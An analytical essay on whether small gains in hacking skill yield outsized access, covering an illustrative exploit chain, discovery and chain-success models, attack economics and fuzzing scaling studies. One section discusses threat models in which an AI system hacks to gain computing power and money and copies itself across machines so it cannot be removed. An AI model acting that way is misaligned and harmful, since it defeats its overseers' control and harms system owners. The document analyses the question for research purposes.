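# Returns to skill in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

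## What returns to skill means in software hacking

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, such as reading another person's files or running their own code on someone else's machine. Criminals, intelligence services, academics and testers whom companies pay to find them first all look for these flaws, and they differ enormously in ability. Economists use "returns to skill" to mean what people gain from being more able. In hacking, it means how much more access or value a person gets from the same effort as their skill increases.

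Some people argue that returns to skill in hacking are unusually steep. If they are right, an AI system only slightly better than everyone else at hacking could gain far more access than its lead suggests. The question has become pressing because AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the main US scientific advisory body, makes this forecast. The panel expects AI to shorten the main stages of an attack and make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out.

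### From a defect to a thousand machines

Suppose a company sells server software for online photo albums. Users upload pictures, and the program reads each file to make a small preview. Each file includes a title. The programmer reserved memory for a 64-character title but forgot to make the program check that the title fits.

That missing check is the defect. Many defects don't affect security, such as one that makes the previews slightly too green. The missing check is a vulnerability because anyone who can upload a picture can use it to write data into memory that uploads should never reach. The preview code is part of the program's attack surface, which is all the code and services an outsider can reach with input. The login page and the search box are also part of it. A billing tool that accepts connections only from computers in the company's office is not, unless an outsider gets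 into the office network.

To trigger the flaw, an attacker uploads a picture with a 500-character title. The extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and the program crashes. An attacker might come up with such a file by reading the code or by fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A crash shows little more than that something is wrong. The attacker can knock the album site offline for a while but has gained no access.

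An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a concrete gain, such as running the attacker's code. To build one here, the attacker has to work out what lies in memory just after the title. Suppose it includes the address of the next instruction the program will run. A title with the right bytes in the right position replaces that address with the address of code the attacker hid in the picture, and the program runs that code instead. Getting from the crash to this point might take an afternoon or several months, and for some flaws nobody ever manages it.

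Makers of operating systems and compilers build in mitigations, which are barriers that make flaws harder to exploit. The album server has two. It shuffles its memory layout every time it starts, so the attacker does not know which address to write. It also runs the preview code in a sandbox, a compartment without permission to touch the rest of the machine. The attacker therefore needs a flaw that leaks a memory address, then the title flaw, then a flaw in the operating system that opens a way out of the sandbox. A sequence of exploits that each get past one barrier is called an exploit chain. At the end of this chain, the attacker controls the machine, can copy every album and password on it, and can use it to reach other computers on the same network.

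All of that took skill and time, but repeating the attack takes very little of either. A thousand other firms run the same album software, and a short script can send the same picture to every one of them. Some attempts will fail because a firm runs a different version or has set up its server differently, but the attacker does not have to rediscover anything.

How long this lasts depends on what the maker knows. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the maker is unaware of it or has not yet fixed it. When the maker finds out, it writes a patch, a corrected version of the code that in this case adds the missing length check. The flaw then becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix, though many systems have not yet installed it. Patching any one of the three flaws on a server breaks the chain there, and the attacker has to find a replacement for that flaw. Servers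 without the patch are more exposed than before, because anyone can now compare the old code with the new and see where the check was missing.

### Three measures that people often confuse

"Better at hacking" could refer to several things in this story. One attacker might find more flaws like the overlong title in a month of work. Another might be the only person able to turn that crash into working code, and a third might choose software that a million firms run instead of a thousand. Each of these has its own measure: new flaws found per unit of effort (the discovery rate), the chance that a known flaw becomes a working exploit (the conversion rate), and the access gained per exploit (its reach). In the simplest case they multiply:

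access gained = effort × discovery rate × conversion rate × reach

In an invented example, a team works 1,000 hours and finds one flaw every 50 hours, so it finds 20. If one in ten becomes a working exploit and each exploit gives access to 500 machines, the team reaches 1,000 machines. A team that is 10 per cent better on all three measures finds 22 flaws, turns 11 per cent of them into working exploits and reaches 550 machines with each, for a total of 1,331, a third more. A team that is 10 per cent better only at finding flaws reaches only 10 per cent more machines.

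The same gain in skill can look steep or modest depending on which steps of an attack it affects, and a result about one step does not carry over to the others. A fuzzing experiment measures discovery and can produce hundreds of crashes without giving access to any system. A test that gives people a known flaw and asks them for an exploit does not measure discovery. Records of real attacks give some evidence about reach, but they reflect the carelessness of the victims as well as the skill of the attacker.

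The formula also has limits. Two exploits against the same album software give access to the same thousand servers, so the second adds almost nothing while the first still works. Reach also depends heavily on factors unrelated to the attacker, such as how many firms bought the product.

Any claim about steepness needs a measure of "slightly better" that is independent of access. Otherwise the claim is true by definition, since one could always call the person with more access much more skilled. The measure might be the share of a fixed set of test problems that someone solves, or years of experience, and the choice can change the answer. For example, going from 98 to 99 per cent on a test is a tiny gain in score but halves the number of failures.

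The definition also holds effort fixed, though effort is hard to estimate. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites earlier work by Lohn and his co-authors, who found cost estimates for offensive operations that varied by six orders of magnitude. AI makes it more important to separate skill from effort. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that an AI agent can be useful to attackers by excelling at any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Only sophistication is clearly skill in the sense used here. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre agent may well break into more systems than one copy, but that is a return to effort. The difference may not matter to someone worried about total damage, but it is essential to the argument about a small lead in skill, because a rival with a weaker system could close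 the gap by running more copies.

### Low ceilings and high ones

In some tasks, extra skill soon stops improving results. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child can learn enough rules in an afternoon to never lose. Even the cleverest person in the world can then do no better than draw against that child.

In chess, small gains in skill keep improving results. Under the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives about 64 per cent and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent, and in the model this is true for both beginners and champions. Machines kept getting stronger after they passed the best humans, and the extra strength kept winning games.

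People disagree about whether most useful work resembles chess in this respect. On a podcast from EFF, an American digital-rights group, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that people who expect superintelligence soon treat most real-world tasks like chess. He added, "We don't think most tasks are like that."

Hacking fits neither game neatly. The attacker plays against code that other people wrote, often years earlier, and that the defenders can change during play. The ceiling may also differ from step to step. If the album software has three flaws, no amount of skill will find a fourth. Conversion could still reward skill steeply, because only a few people might be able to exploit those three.

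### The claim and its three reasons

The claim under test is that extra skill matters more in hacking than in most fields. Its supporters give three reasons. First, software has such a large attack surface that a better searcher can nearly always find another flaw. Second, one flaw can be enough to get in, so an attacker who finds one that everyone else missed does not need to be better at everything. Third, a working attack can be copied with almost no effort, so the reward for one success grows with the number of systems that share the flaw.

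These ideas are not new. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected scholars' arguments about whether cyber conflict favours attack or defence, and found nine for each side. The arguments for offence include "Attackers only need one success", and those for defence include "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both apply to the album server, where one careless line of code gave the attacker a way to begin, but the attacker still had to get past every barrier after it. A longer list of 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, which Lohn took from other scholars, includes the ease of copying information and capabilities and the claim that superiority is fleeting.

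Lohn's question is different from the question about skill. If any teenager could break into servers, attackers would have an overwhelming advantage, but extra skill would be worth very little. Defenders would be winning if only the ten best people in the world could break in, yet returns to skill at the very top would be enormous. Evidence that attackers are doing well therefore does not show that they are being rewarded for skill.

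An attack that is easy to copy can spread to more attackers as well as to more targets. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026), Bruce Schneier, a long-standing writer on computer security, distinguishes skill from ability. "Script kiddies", a somewhat contemptuous hacker term for people who understand little about computers and use tools that others wrote, have the ability without the skill, and AI is widening that gap. The person who wrote the tool got a large return on skill while it was secret, but lost that lead once everyone had it, even though the tool works as well as before. One reader commented that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is a fair point about access, but more attackers may still do more damage to the servers that the tool does open.

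### Where the claim enters the argument about AI

Steep returns to hacking skill would matter to anyone who buys or sells software, but the claim that returns are steep matters most in arguments about the risk from advanced AI. Carlsmith (2021) makes one such argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". He lists hacking among these tasks, along with scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

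Carlsmith writes that a system that breaks into computers easily can more easily gain computing power, steal money and information, or take control of automated infrastructure. If it has copied itself onto an unknown number of machines, it could be very hard to get rid of. But he adds that even a system that is very good at hacking in some absolute sense would have to succeed against "the evolving cybersecurity defenses of its own time", and the defenders may have AI as well. He also warns against assuming that a system that is "better than human" is "arbitrarily capable".

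This part of the report draws on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists hacking among the "superpowers" that an AI system might have. Bostrom had in mind a system that greatly excels at hacking. The claim about returns to skill, that a modest lead might be enough, is stronger in one respect. If it is true, systems become dangerous at a lower level of ability than Bostrom's account requires. Otherwise, a system could be the best hacker in the world, satisfy that part of Carlsmith's definition, and still gain little from its skill.

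Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubt that high skill turns into power so readily. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they attribute much confusion to the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence, and propose treating capability and power separately (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (by dkalish) summarises the disagreement: people who worry about superintelligence think a more capable model is more or less bound to be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. In a follow-up guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, the two restate their thesis as a "long causal chain" between gains in AI capability and effects on society, with the benefits and risks arriving only when people deploy the technology. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive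 gradually at first but disputes that this makes AI a normal technology.

They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Hacking is not one of these two areas, and the general doubt fits it less well. Much of the delay between a capable technology and its effects comes from organisations that are slow to adopt it, and an attacker does not need the victim to adopt anything. The doubt still applies in part, because an intruder on the album server has to turn stolen photographs and passwords into money or influence before the owner notices or installs the patch.

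## Why one flaw, long chains and cheap copying could reward skill steeply

Each of the three reasons to expect steep returns can be expressed as a short formula. The formulas are unrealistic, but working through them shows where a small lead in skill grows into a large one, and under what assumptions.

### One flaw among 500 components

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *q* of finding a usable flaw in each of a product's *n* components, independently of the others. The chance of finding no flaws is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent and 500 components, the attacker has about a 99 per cent chance of finding a flaw that gets them into the product.

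This is a good argument that large software is hard to defend, but a poor one for steep returns to skill, because the attacker's chance of getting in never rises faster, in proportion, than *q*. At a *q* of 0.01 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent. Ten times the skill raises it to 39 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises it to 99 per cent, leaving almost nothing to gain.

A small lead is worth more when other people search the same code. If the maker has already fixed every flaw that people of ordinary ability can find, an attacker of ordinary ability finds nothing. A slightly better attacker, who has a 1-in-500 chance of finding a flaw the others missed in any given component, has a 63 per cent chance of getting into a product with 500 components. A larger product magnifies the lead, provided that defenders have fixed the easier flaws.

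In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that defenders cannot count on finding an attacker's bug first. In his example, a product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which a tester would hit on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants a list of informers from the British Army's computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, for a total of 10,000,000 testing hours a year.

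A million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours yield one bug per 1,000 hours of testing, so Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in a year and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's own inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1 per cent, so the error understates his case. After ten years Paddy will have found ten bugs, and Brian will have found only about a tenth of the million.

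Paddy wins without being cleverer than Brian. Every bug in the example is equally hard to find, and Paddy spends one ten-thousandth of Brian's effort. If he were twice as good, he would find two bugs a year when he needed only one. In his later textbook, *Security Engineering*, Anderson describes models of this kind, which have no term for skill because a system's dependability depends only on the quality of the original code and the total time people spend testing it.

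Anderson considered three ways out of the trap. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers or a black market to trade in. A hacker a hundred times as productive could do without the volunteers, but that return is still proportional to skill. Second, the maker could perhaps shrink the security-critical part of the system until testers can find all its bugs, though Anderson thought commercial pressure made this unlikely. Third, one fix might remove many bugs at once. If half of them were overflows like the overlong title, for example, a new compiler might remove that half.

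That last possibility undermines the assumption of independence. If the same team wrote all 500 components with the same habits and the same borrowed code, flaws will tend to appear in many of them or in none. In the extreme case, where either all 500 have a flaw or none do, the chance of getting in falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Real software lies somewhere between independence and this extreme. The next section considers how quickly search gets harder as people remove flaws.

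### Programming a machine that nobody designed

The formula also counts every usable flaw as a way in, but on the album server the overlong title at first only crashed the program. The security researcher Thomas Dullien, also known as Halvar Flake, has given the best-known account of how an attacker gets from a crash to a break-in. In his 2016 talk *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, he asked what is happening when someone writes an exploit.

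His answer starts with the states the programmer intended the preview program to have, such as waiting for a picture, reading the title or drawing the preview. The program is meant to have a limited number of these states and fixed rules for moving between them. A real computer represents them by arranging its memory in certain ways. But its memory can also be arranged in a vast number of other ways that match nothing the programmer intended, which Dullien calls weird states.

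The overlong title pushes the computer into a weird state, in which the preview code keeps reading the attacker's file but works on scrambled memory. Each further piece of the file changes that memory in a particular way, so the file acts as a kind of program and the broken server as a kind of computer that runs it. This accidental computer is the "weird machine". Writing an exploit means working out which instructions the machine accepts and stringing them together until it does something that the rules forbid.

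Nobody designed the weird machine, and it has no manual. Each flaw produces a different one, and some can do very little. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formally defines an exploit, which makes it possible in some cases to prove that a flawed program cannot be exploited, however skilled the attacker.

If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in each of the 500 components but can exploit only one flaw in ten, the chance of getting in drops from 99 per cent to 39 per cent. Someone who can exploit two in ten has a 63 per cent chance, so extra skill is useful again.

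Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) build on Dullien's distinction in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* A crashing input may not give the attacker a useful primitive, a small, dependable power such as reading one chosen memory address. A primitive may not lead to a reliable exploit, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-protected target. They conclude that cheaper bug finding does not increase attackers' capabilities evenly.

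Some break-ins don't need a weird machine. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) points out that a program can behave in ways its designers never intended without entering a weird state, and that Dullien's definition leaves such cases out. For example, if the album site shows a stranger's private pictures to any visitor who changes a number in the web address, anyone who notices this already has access, so skill at turning flaws into exploits gives no further advantage.

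### Four barriers in a row

When mitigations surround a flaw, the attacker has to get past each of them. If each of *k* links in an exploit chain succeeds with probability *p*, and the links are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*^*k*. Compare an attacker who gets past any one barrier 30 per cent of the time with another who does so 90 per cent of the time:

| Barriers | Weaker attacker (*p* = 0.3) | Stronger attacker (*p* = 0.9) | Ratio |
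|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | 9 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% | 27 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 66% | 81 |

With four barriers, the stronger attacker is three times as likely to get past each one and 81 times as likely to get past them all. Each added barrier lowers both attackers' chances, but it lowers the weaker attacker's by a much larger proportion. With a single barrier, a one-point increase in *p*, the percentage chance of getting past each barrier, raises the chance of success by one point at any skill level. With four, the same increase adds about a tenth of a point at *p* = 0.3 and three points at *p* = 0.9.

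The chain also changes how much a skilled searcher gains from large software. Suppose each barrier has 500 components and one usable flaw in any of them is enough to pass it. An attacker then needs a *q* of about 0.07 per cent to pass a barrier 30 per cent of the time, and about 0.46 per cent to pass it 90 per cent of the time. An attacker with the higher *q*, who is a little over six times as good at finding usable flaws, is 81 times as likely to get through all four barriers but only three times as likely to get through one.

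*Offense at Scale*, an article from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, claims that each layer of defence reduces the return on the next unit of attacker effort. This is compatible with long chains rewarding skill steeply. An hour of work can gain any attacker less behind four barriers than behind one, while the gap between strong and weak attackers grows.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the barriers fail independently. Suppose 30 per cent of firms are careless about everything, so that all four barriers fail there, and the other 70 per cent are careful about everything. Each barrier would fail 30 per cent of the time, so the model would predict that the chain works in fewer than one case in a hundred. It would actually work in 30. The barriers after the first would stop no further attacks, and the gap between the two attackers would go back to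 a factor of three. Similarly, if the attacker can use the title flaw to read memory as well as to overwrite it, the shuffled memory layout is no longer a separate barrier. Dependence between links can also help the defender, for instance when an owner notices the first break-in and disconnects the server.

The factor of 81 also assumes a single attempt at the whole chain. That is reasonable for a live attack in which one failure alerts the owner, but less so for someone who builds the exploit in private on their own copy of the album software, because they can keep each link once it works and go on to the next. If each try at a link is independent of earlier tries, the weaker attacker needs about 13 tries on average to finish four links and the stronger one about four. The weaker attacker therefore needs about three times as much effort, but will eventually succeed given enough time.

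But a *p* of 0.3 could also mean that the weaker attacker understands three kinds of barrier out of ten and will never get past the other seven. In that case, trying again doesn't help, and the factor of 81 remains. Much of the disagreement over steep returns depends on which interpretation is closer to the truth, and controlled tests of AI models on chains offer some evidence.

### A fixed cost spread over many targets

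Once the chain works, the attacker can reuse it against other targets. Suppose building it costs $500,000, 40 per cent of the servers that run the software are unpatched, and each break-in brings in $1,000. The profit from attacking *N* servers that run the software is then $400 × *N* − $500,000. The attacker loses $420,000 with 200 servers, breaks even with 1,250, and makes $3.5 million with 10,000.

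Copying multiplies every attacker's takings equally, so it does not favour the skilled on its own. The fixed cost does favour them, but mostly near the break-even point. If a better attacker can do the same work for $400,000, they make $40,000 from 1,100 targets, while the less skilled attacker would lose $60,000 and so would not attack. With 10,000 targets, the better attacker makes $3.6 million and the other $3.5 million, a difference of 3 per cent. Speed makes a bigger difference, because an attacker who has the exploit ready before any server has the patch collects from all 10,000 and makes $9.5 million.

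The model treats the thousandth break-in as free, but Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that no attack is free. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with spam or a worm, a program that spreads by itself. He thinks most kinds of attack are not scalable, because they take effort for each victim. An email based on research into its recipient works better than a generic one, but the research takes as much work for the thousandth victim as for the first. If each album server needs $300 of attention, whether or not the attack on it succeeds, the profit from 10,000 targets falls from $3.5 million to $500,000. At $400 each, the attacker can't recover the cost of the exploit, however many servers they target.

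The $1,000 may also be too high. Herley writes that turning access into money is "a lot harder than it looks", because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and most stolen passwords are worthless. In the underground market he describes, buyers paid about $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected machines. At 18 cents a machine, the attacker in the example would need about seven million targets to recover $500,000. The machines sold there were mostly ordinary people's computers, though, and a company's server full of customer records may be worth far more.

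The work needed to develop an exploit also discourages attackers from building a second one. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams model the best strategy for a mass attacker when exploits take a lot of work to develop and little to reuse. Their attacker uses only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefers flaws that are easy to exploit and is slow to take up new ones. They report that data on two million attack signatures fit these predictions. Someone who can exploit five flaws in the album software has little advantage over someone who can exploit one, until that one stops working.

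### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

Anderson retells a story by the economist Jack Hirshleifer about an island where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. Similarly, if attackers always found a system's weakest point, almost any carelessness would be enough to let them in.

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a person's weakest link matters only if an attacker has singled that person out. About 20 per cent of internet users had a pet's name or an important date as a password, but far fewer than 20 per cent lost money each year. Most criminals attack millions of people at once and cannot tell in advance who is careless, so their return is an average over everyone they attack.

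In their model, the expected take from each user is the chance that the user falls for the attack times the money it would bring. The attacker's expected profit is the sum of these amounts over all users, times the chance that the bank fails to stop the fraud, minus the cost of reaching everybody. Careful users lower the sum. If the expected income falls below the cost, the attack never happens, and careless users escape too.

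They consider somebody with $100 in a bank account and their dog's name as the password. A thief who knows this can easily take the $100. Now suppose that 1 per cent of users choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of those users, and that it can also find the bank username for 1 per cent of that smaller group. The thief gets into one account per million users attacked. Other people will also think of an attack this simple. If a hundred thieves try it, they all get into the same account and share the $100. Each earns an average of $1 per million users, far less than it costs to search for a million dogs' names.

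Herley shows how hard it is for a thief to pick out the careless users in advance when there are few of them. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the thief needs one attack in 20 to be profitable, the thief must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. For comparison, he cites figures by which a positive mammogram, a test with decades of research behind it, is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he concludes that criminals who put effort into each victim need targets whose wealth is both concentrated and easy to see.

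This is a strong objection to the idea that one flaw is always enough, though Florêncio and Herley limit its scope. They model ordinary consumers and attackers who only want money, and exclude spies, personal enemies and anyone else who cares about one particular victim. An attacker with a particular victim in mind does look for the weakest link, and the formulas for components and chains describe that attacker much better than they describe a bank thief. The objection is also weaker for software flaws than for passwords, because servers often reveal which version they run, so an attacker can skip the patched ones.

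If attacks must make money on average, returns to skill jump at the break-even point. Below it, a better technique earns nothing because the attack still loses money. A small improvement that takes the attack past break-even makes it profitable to attack all the targets at once.

### When tailored attacks become cheap

Anything that lowers the cost of an attack moves that line. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents lower the cost of attacks that used to need effort for each victim. Understanding a program, writing the exploit and checking that it works cost about the same whether ten firms use the program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to make this work cheap enough that obscure and badly maintained systems become worth attacking too.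 An agent could also read the files on each server it enters and work out what would hurt that owner most.

Some invented figures show how this answers Florêncio and Herley. Suppose a tailored attack on a small firm brings in $10,000 when it works. If each attempt takes $2,000 of a person's labour, one in five must succeed to break even. If an agent can make the attempt for $20, one in 500 is enough. An agent that succeeds only one time in a hundred would make an average profit of $80 per attempt.

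Irregular calls the old protection "attacker scarcity". On this view, a software firm with 50 staff has been fairly safe even with poor defences, because the people able to break into it had richer targets. Neither Irregular, which sells security evaluations, nor Zhuo and colleagues, who are arguing a position, measures how many such firms criminals now attack. Pesoli and colleagues add that attackers already have cheaper ways in, such as stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, which is a reason to expect slower change.

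If Zhuo and colleagues are right, small firms are in more danger, but the case for steep returns to skill is no stronger. They write that AI agents "do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers". An agent that succeeds twice in a hundred attempts instead of once makes $180 instead of $80, and as attempts get cheaper the ratio between those profits approaches two, so the return is in proportion to skill. A rival could match it by running twice as many cheap agents against new targets.

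But other attackers would soon reach the same targets. Florêncio and Herley point out that attackers who succeed against the same victim have to share what the victim loses, so the easiest victims are the least rewarding. Suppose a hundred groups run similar agents against the same 10,000 servers, each worth $1,000, and all can break into the same 4,000. Each group makes $40,000 on average. If one group has a slightly better agent that can also break into 100 servers no other group can, it has 2.5 per cent more targets but makes $140,000, three and a half times as much as the others. This applies only when one attacker's gain leaves less for the others, as with money in an account. A spy who copies a firm's files loses nothing if someone else has copied them too.

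## How fast new flaws get harder to find

Real bugs vary widely in how hard they are to find, unlike those in Anderson's story of Paddy and Brian, which are all equally hard. Some crash a program within seconds of testing, and others survive for years. The faster new bugs get harder to find, the fewer an extra hour or an extra computer yields. Fuzzing is a good way to measure this because a machine can run the same search many times.

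### How a fuzzer searches

To fuzz the album server, a tester gives the fuzzer an ordinary picture file. The fuzzer changes a few bytes at random, passes the result to the preview code and tries again, often thousands of times a second. A black-box fuzzer detects only whether the program crashed. A grey-box fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reached, known as its coverage, and keeps any input that reached new code to change further. If the preview code rejects every file that lacks the right opening bytes, a grey-box fuzzer that has a file with those bytes can use later tries to test the code after the check, including the code that copies the title.

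*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. Böhme and Falk asked what adding machines would achieve once the existing ones stopped finding anything.

### Twice the machines for one more bug

Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer, a grey-box fuzzer from Google, for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, with four repetitions. They also ran it on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, and repeated those runs 20 times. They ran AFL, another grey-box fuzzer, on six more programs, including the network monitor Wireshark, mostly for 96 hours at a time. Together, the experiments used more than four years of processor time.

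Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines in their main results by dividing the time of each discovery in a real run by the number of machines they wanted to model. So a bug that one machine found after six hours counts as a bug that eight machines find in 45 minutes. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead.

Each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new bugs. With the number of machines on a logarithmic scale, a straight line explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in bug counts. If each doubling adds one bug, finding ten more bugs in the same 24 hours takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many machines, so someone with 100 machines would need 102,400. The number of bugs per doubling depends on the program, and a program that nobody has tested before may yield several per doubling.

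Finding the same bugs sooner takes much less extra computing than finding new ones, because doubling the machines halves the time. In one example, 512 machines would cut the time needed to crash 166 of the test runs from almost six hours to under a minute. But this follows directly from the method, which divides every time by 512. Böhme and Falk actually measured how discoveries slow down during a run. Under their rule, the last three hours of a six-hour run add about as many bugs as minutes 45 to 90.

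Coverage of some programs fell short of the straight line. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly jumped, so Böhme and Falk kept fuzzing it for three months and found two straight stretches with different slopes. A fuzzer may be stuck at a check for a long time, then get past it and reach new code.

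A small test with up to 32 real machines measured only code coverage. Fuzzers that shared their useful inputs covered far more code than fuzzers that worked separately. Without sharing, 32 grey-box fuzzers did little better than 32 black-box ones. Making up for a weaker fuzzer by running more copies therefore also requires the copies to share inputs.

### Why the remaining bugs are the rare ones

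Böhme and Falk explain the slowdown with a model of a black-box fuzzer. Each input it generates has some small chance *p* of triggering a particular bug. As with the 500 components, the chance of triggering the bug within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is close to zero when *n* is much smaller than 1/*p* and close to one when *n* is much larger.

Suppose one bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs will find about eleven of these bugs on average. Because each bug is half as common as the one before, doubling the inputs to two million adds only about one more. A billion inputs, a thousand times as many as a million, will find about 21.

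To check whether this produces the curve they had measured, Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 imaginary bugs with chances spread in this way. The simulated curves looked like the real ones, though the two researchers say this does not prove the rule. The rule fails when only one bug is left or when all the bugs are equally rare. In those cases, the chance of finding a particular bug rises roughly in proportion to the number of machines, up to a limit.

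Anderson's million equally hard bugs are such a case, and his conclusion depends on their being equally hard to find. If some bugs are far easier to find than others, the one that Paddy finds in 1,000 hours is probably an easy one, and Brian will almost certainly have found it in his ten million. Unequal difficulty therefore helps a defender who searches in much the same way as the attacker, but not one whose attacker uses a method that makes different bugs easy to find.

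### More computing power or a better search

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use one formula for both human testers and fuzzers:

R = C × *t*^(−α)

Here R is the number of new flaws a searcher finds per week, *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, C is roughly the rate at the start, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. If α is 0, the rate never falls. If α is 1, the rate in week ten is a tenth of C, and the total number found grows by the same amount each time the search time doubles, as in Böhme and Falk's curve. The total grows faster than that curve if α is below 1 and approaches a ceiling if α is above 1.

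Lohn and Jackson took their α values from earlier studies, using 2 to 4 for black-box fuzzers and about 0.4 for people in a bug-bounty programme, in which a firm pays outsiders to report flaws. They put C at about 85.5 for a fuzzer testing the video library FFmpeg and about 6 for the people. The fuzzer's C is a rough estimate based on 400 crashes in 18 days, and it counts bugs of every kind, whereas the human figure counts only vulnerabilities.

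They then compare a black-box fuzzer, the people, an AI system that works ten times as fast as the people, and an AI system that starts at the people's rate but has an α one-tenth of theirs. The fuzzer starts fast but soon slows sharply. With α at 3, it finds about one new bug every twelve weeks by the tenth week, and it finds at most 43 more bugs after the first week. The totals below follow from the formula, assuming that ten times the speed means ten times as many attempts each week.

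| Searcher | α | Flaws found in one year | Flaws found in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a bug-bounty programme | 0.4 | 107 | 426 |
| AI system, ten times as fast | 0.4 | 426 | 1,697 |
| AI system with a smaller α | 0.04 | 278 | 2,531 |

The faster system finds in one year exactly what the people find in ten. It moves along the same curve faster, and ten times the computing power gives it about four times as many flaws. The system with the smaller α, a kind of searcher that Lohn and Jackson call creative, follows a different curve. It has found fewer flaws than the faster system after one year, but overtakes it after about three years because it keeps finding new flaws after the obvious ones are gone.

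Buying computing power moves a searcher along a curve, while skill can move them to a better one. The data do not cleanly separate these effects. A high C can mean a good tester or bad software, and the α of 0.4 describes a crowd, whose members may do well partly because they look in different places. One person working alone might stop finding new flaws much sooner.

Some improvements in a tool don't produce a better curve. In Böhme and Falk's model, doubling the chance of finding every bug has the same effect as doubling the number of inputs. If that adds one bug, a tool that is 10 per cent more efficient adds about a seventh of a bug. Böhme and Falk nevertheless compare small gains in the chance of finding bugs to compound interest, with large benefits in the long run. Skill helps much more when it changes which bugs are rare. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results,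 Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of altering inputs and better feedback can reduce the effort of finding a bug "by orders of magnitude". For instance, a fuzzer that understands picture formats wastes far fewer tries on files that the album server rejects at once.

A small lead in efficiency helps very little in a heavily tested program, which weakens the claim that returns to skill are steep. But a lead that comes from a different way of searching supports the claim, because a rival still searching the old way needs about 1,024 times as many machines to find ten more bugs. A weaker system therefore cannot always catch up by running more copies.

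The curve applies to one program at a time, so the owner of the weaker system can do better by testing other programs. Instead of using 1,024 machines to find ten more bugs in Chrome, they could give one machine to each of 1,024 programs that nobody has tested. Another practitioner, Henk Poley, made this point to Böhme and Falk when he called "fuzzing everything a little" lucrative. There is so much software that the returns to plain effort stay high for an attacker who does not mind which system they get into.

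The curve may have a different shape for AI models that read code. Tests that let the models use more tokens, the units of text they process, provide evidence on whether it does.

### Do the flaws ever run out?

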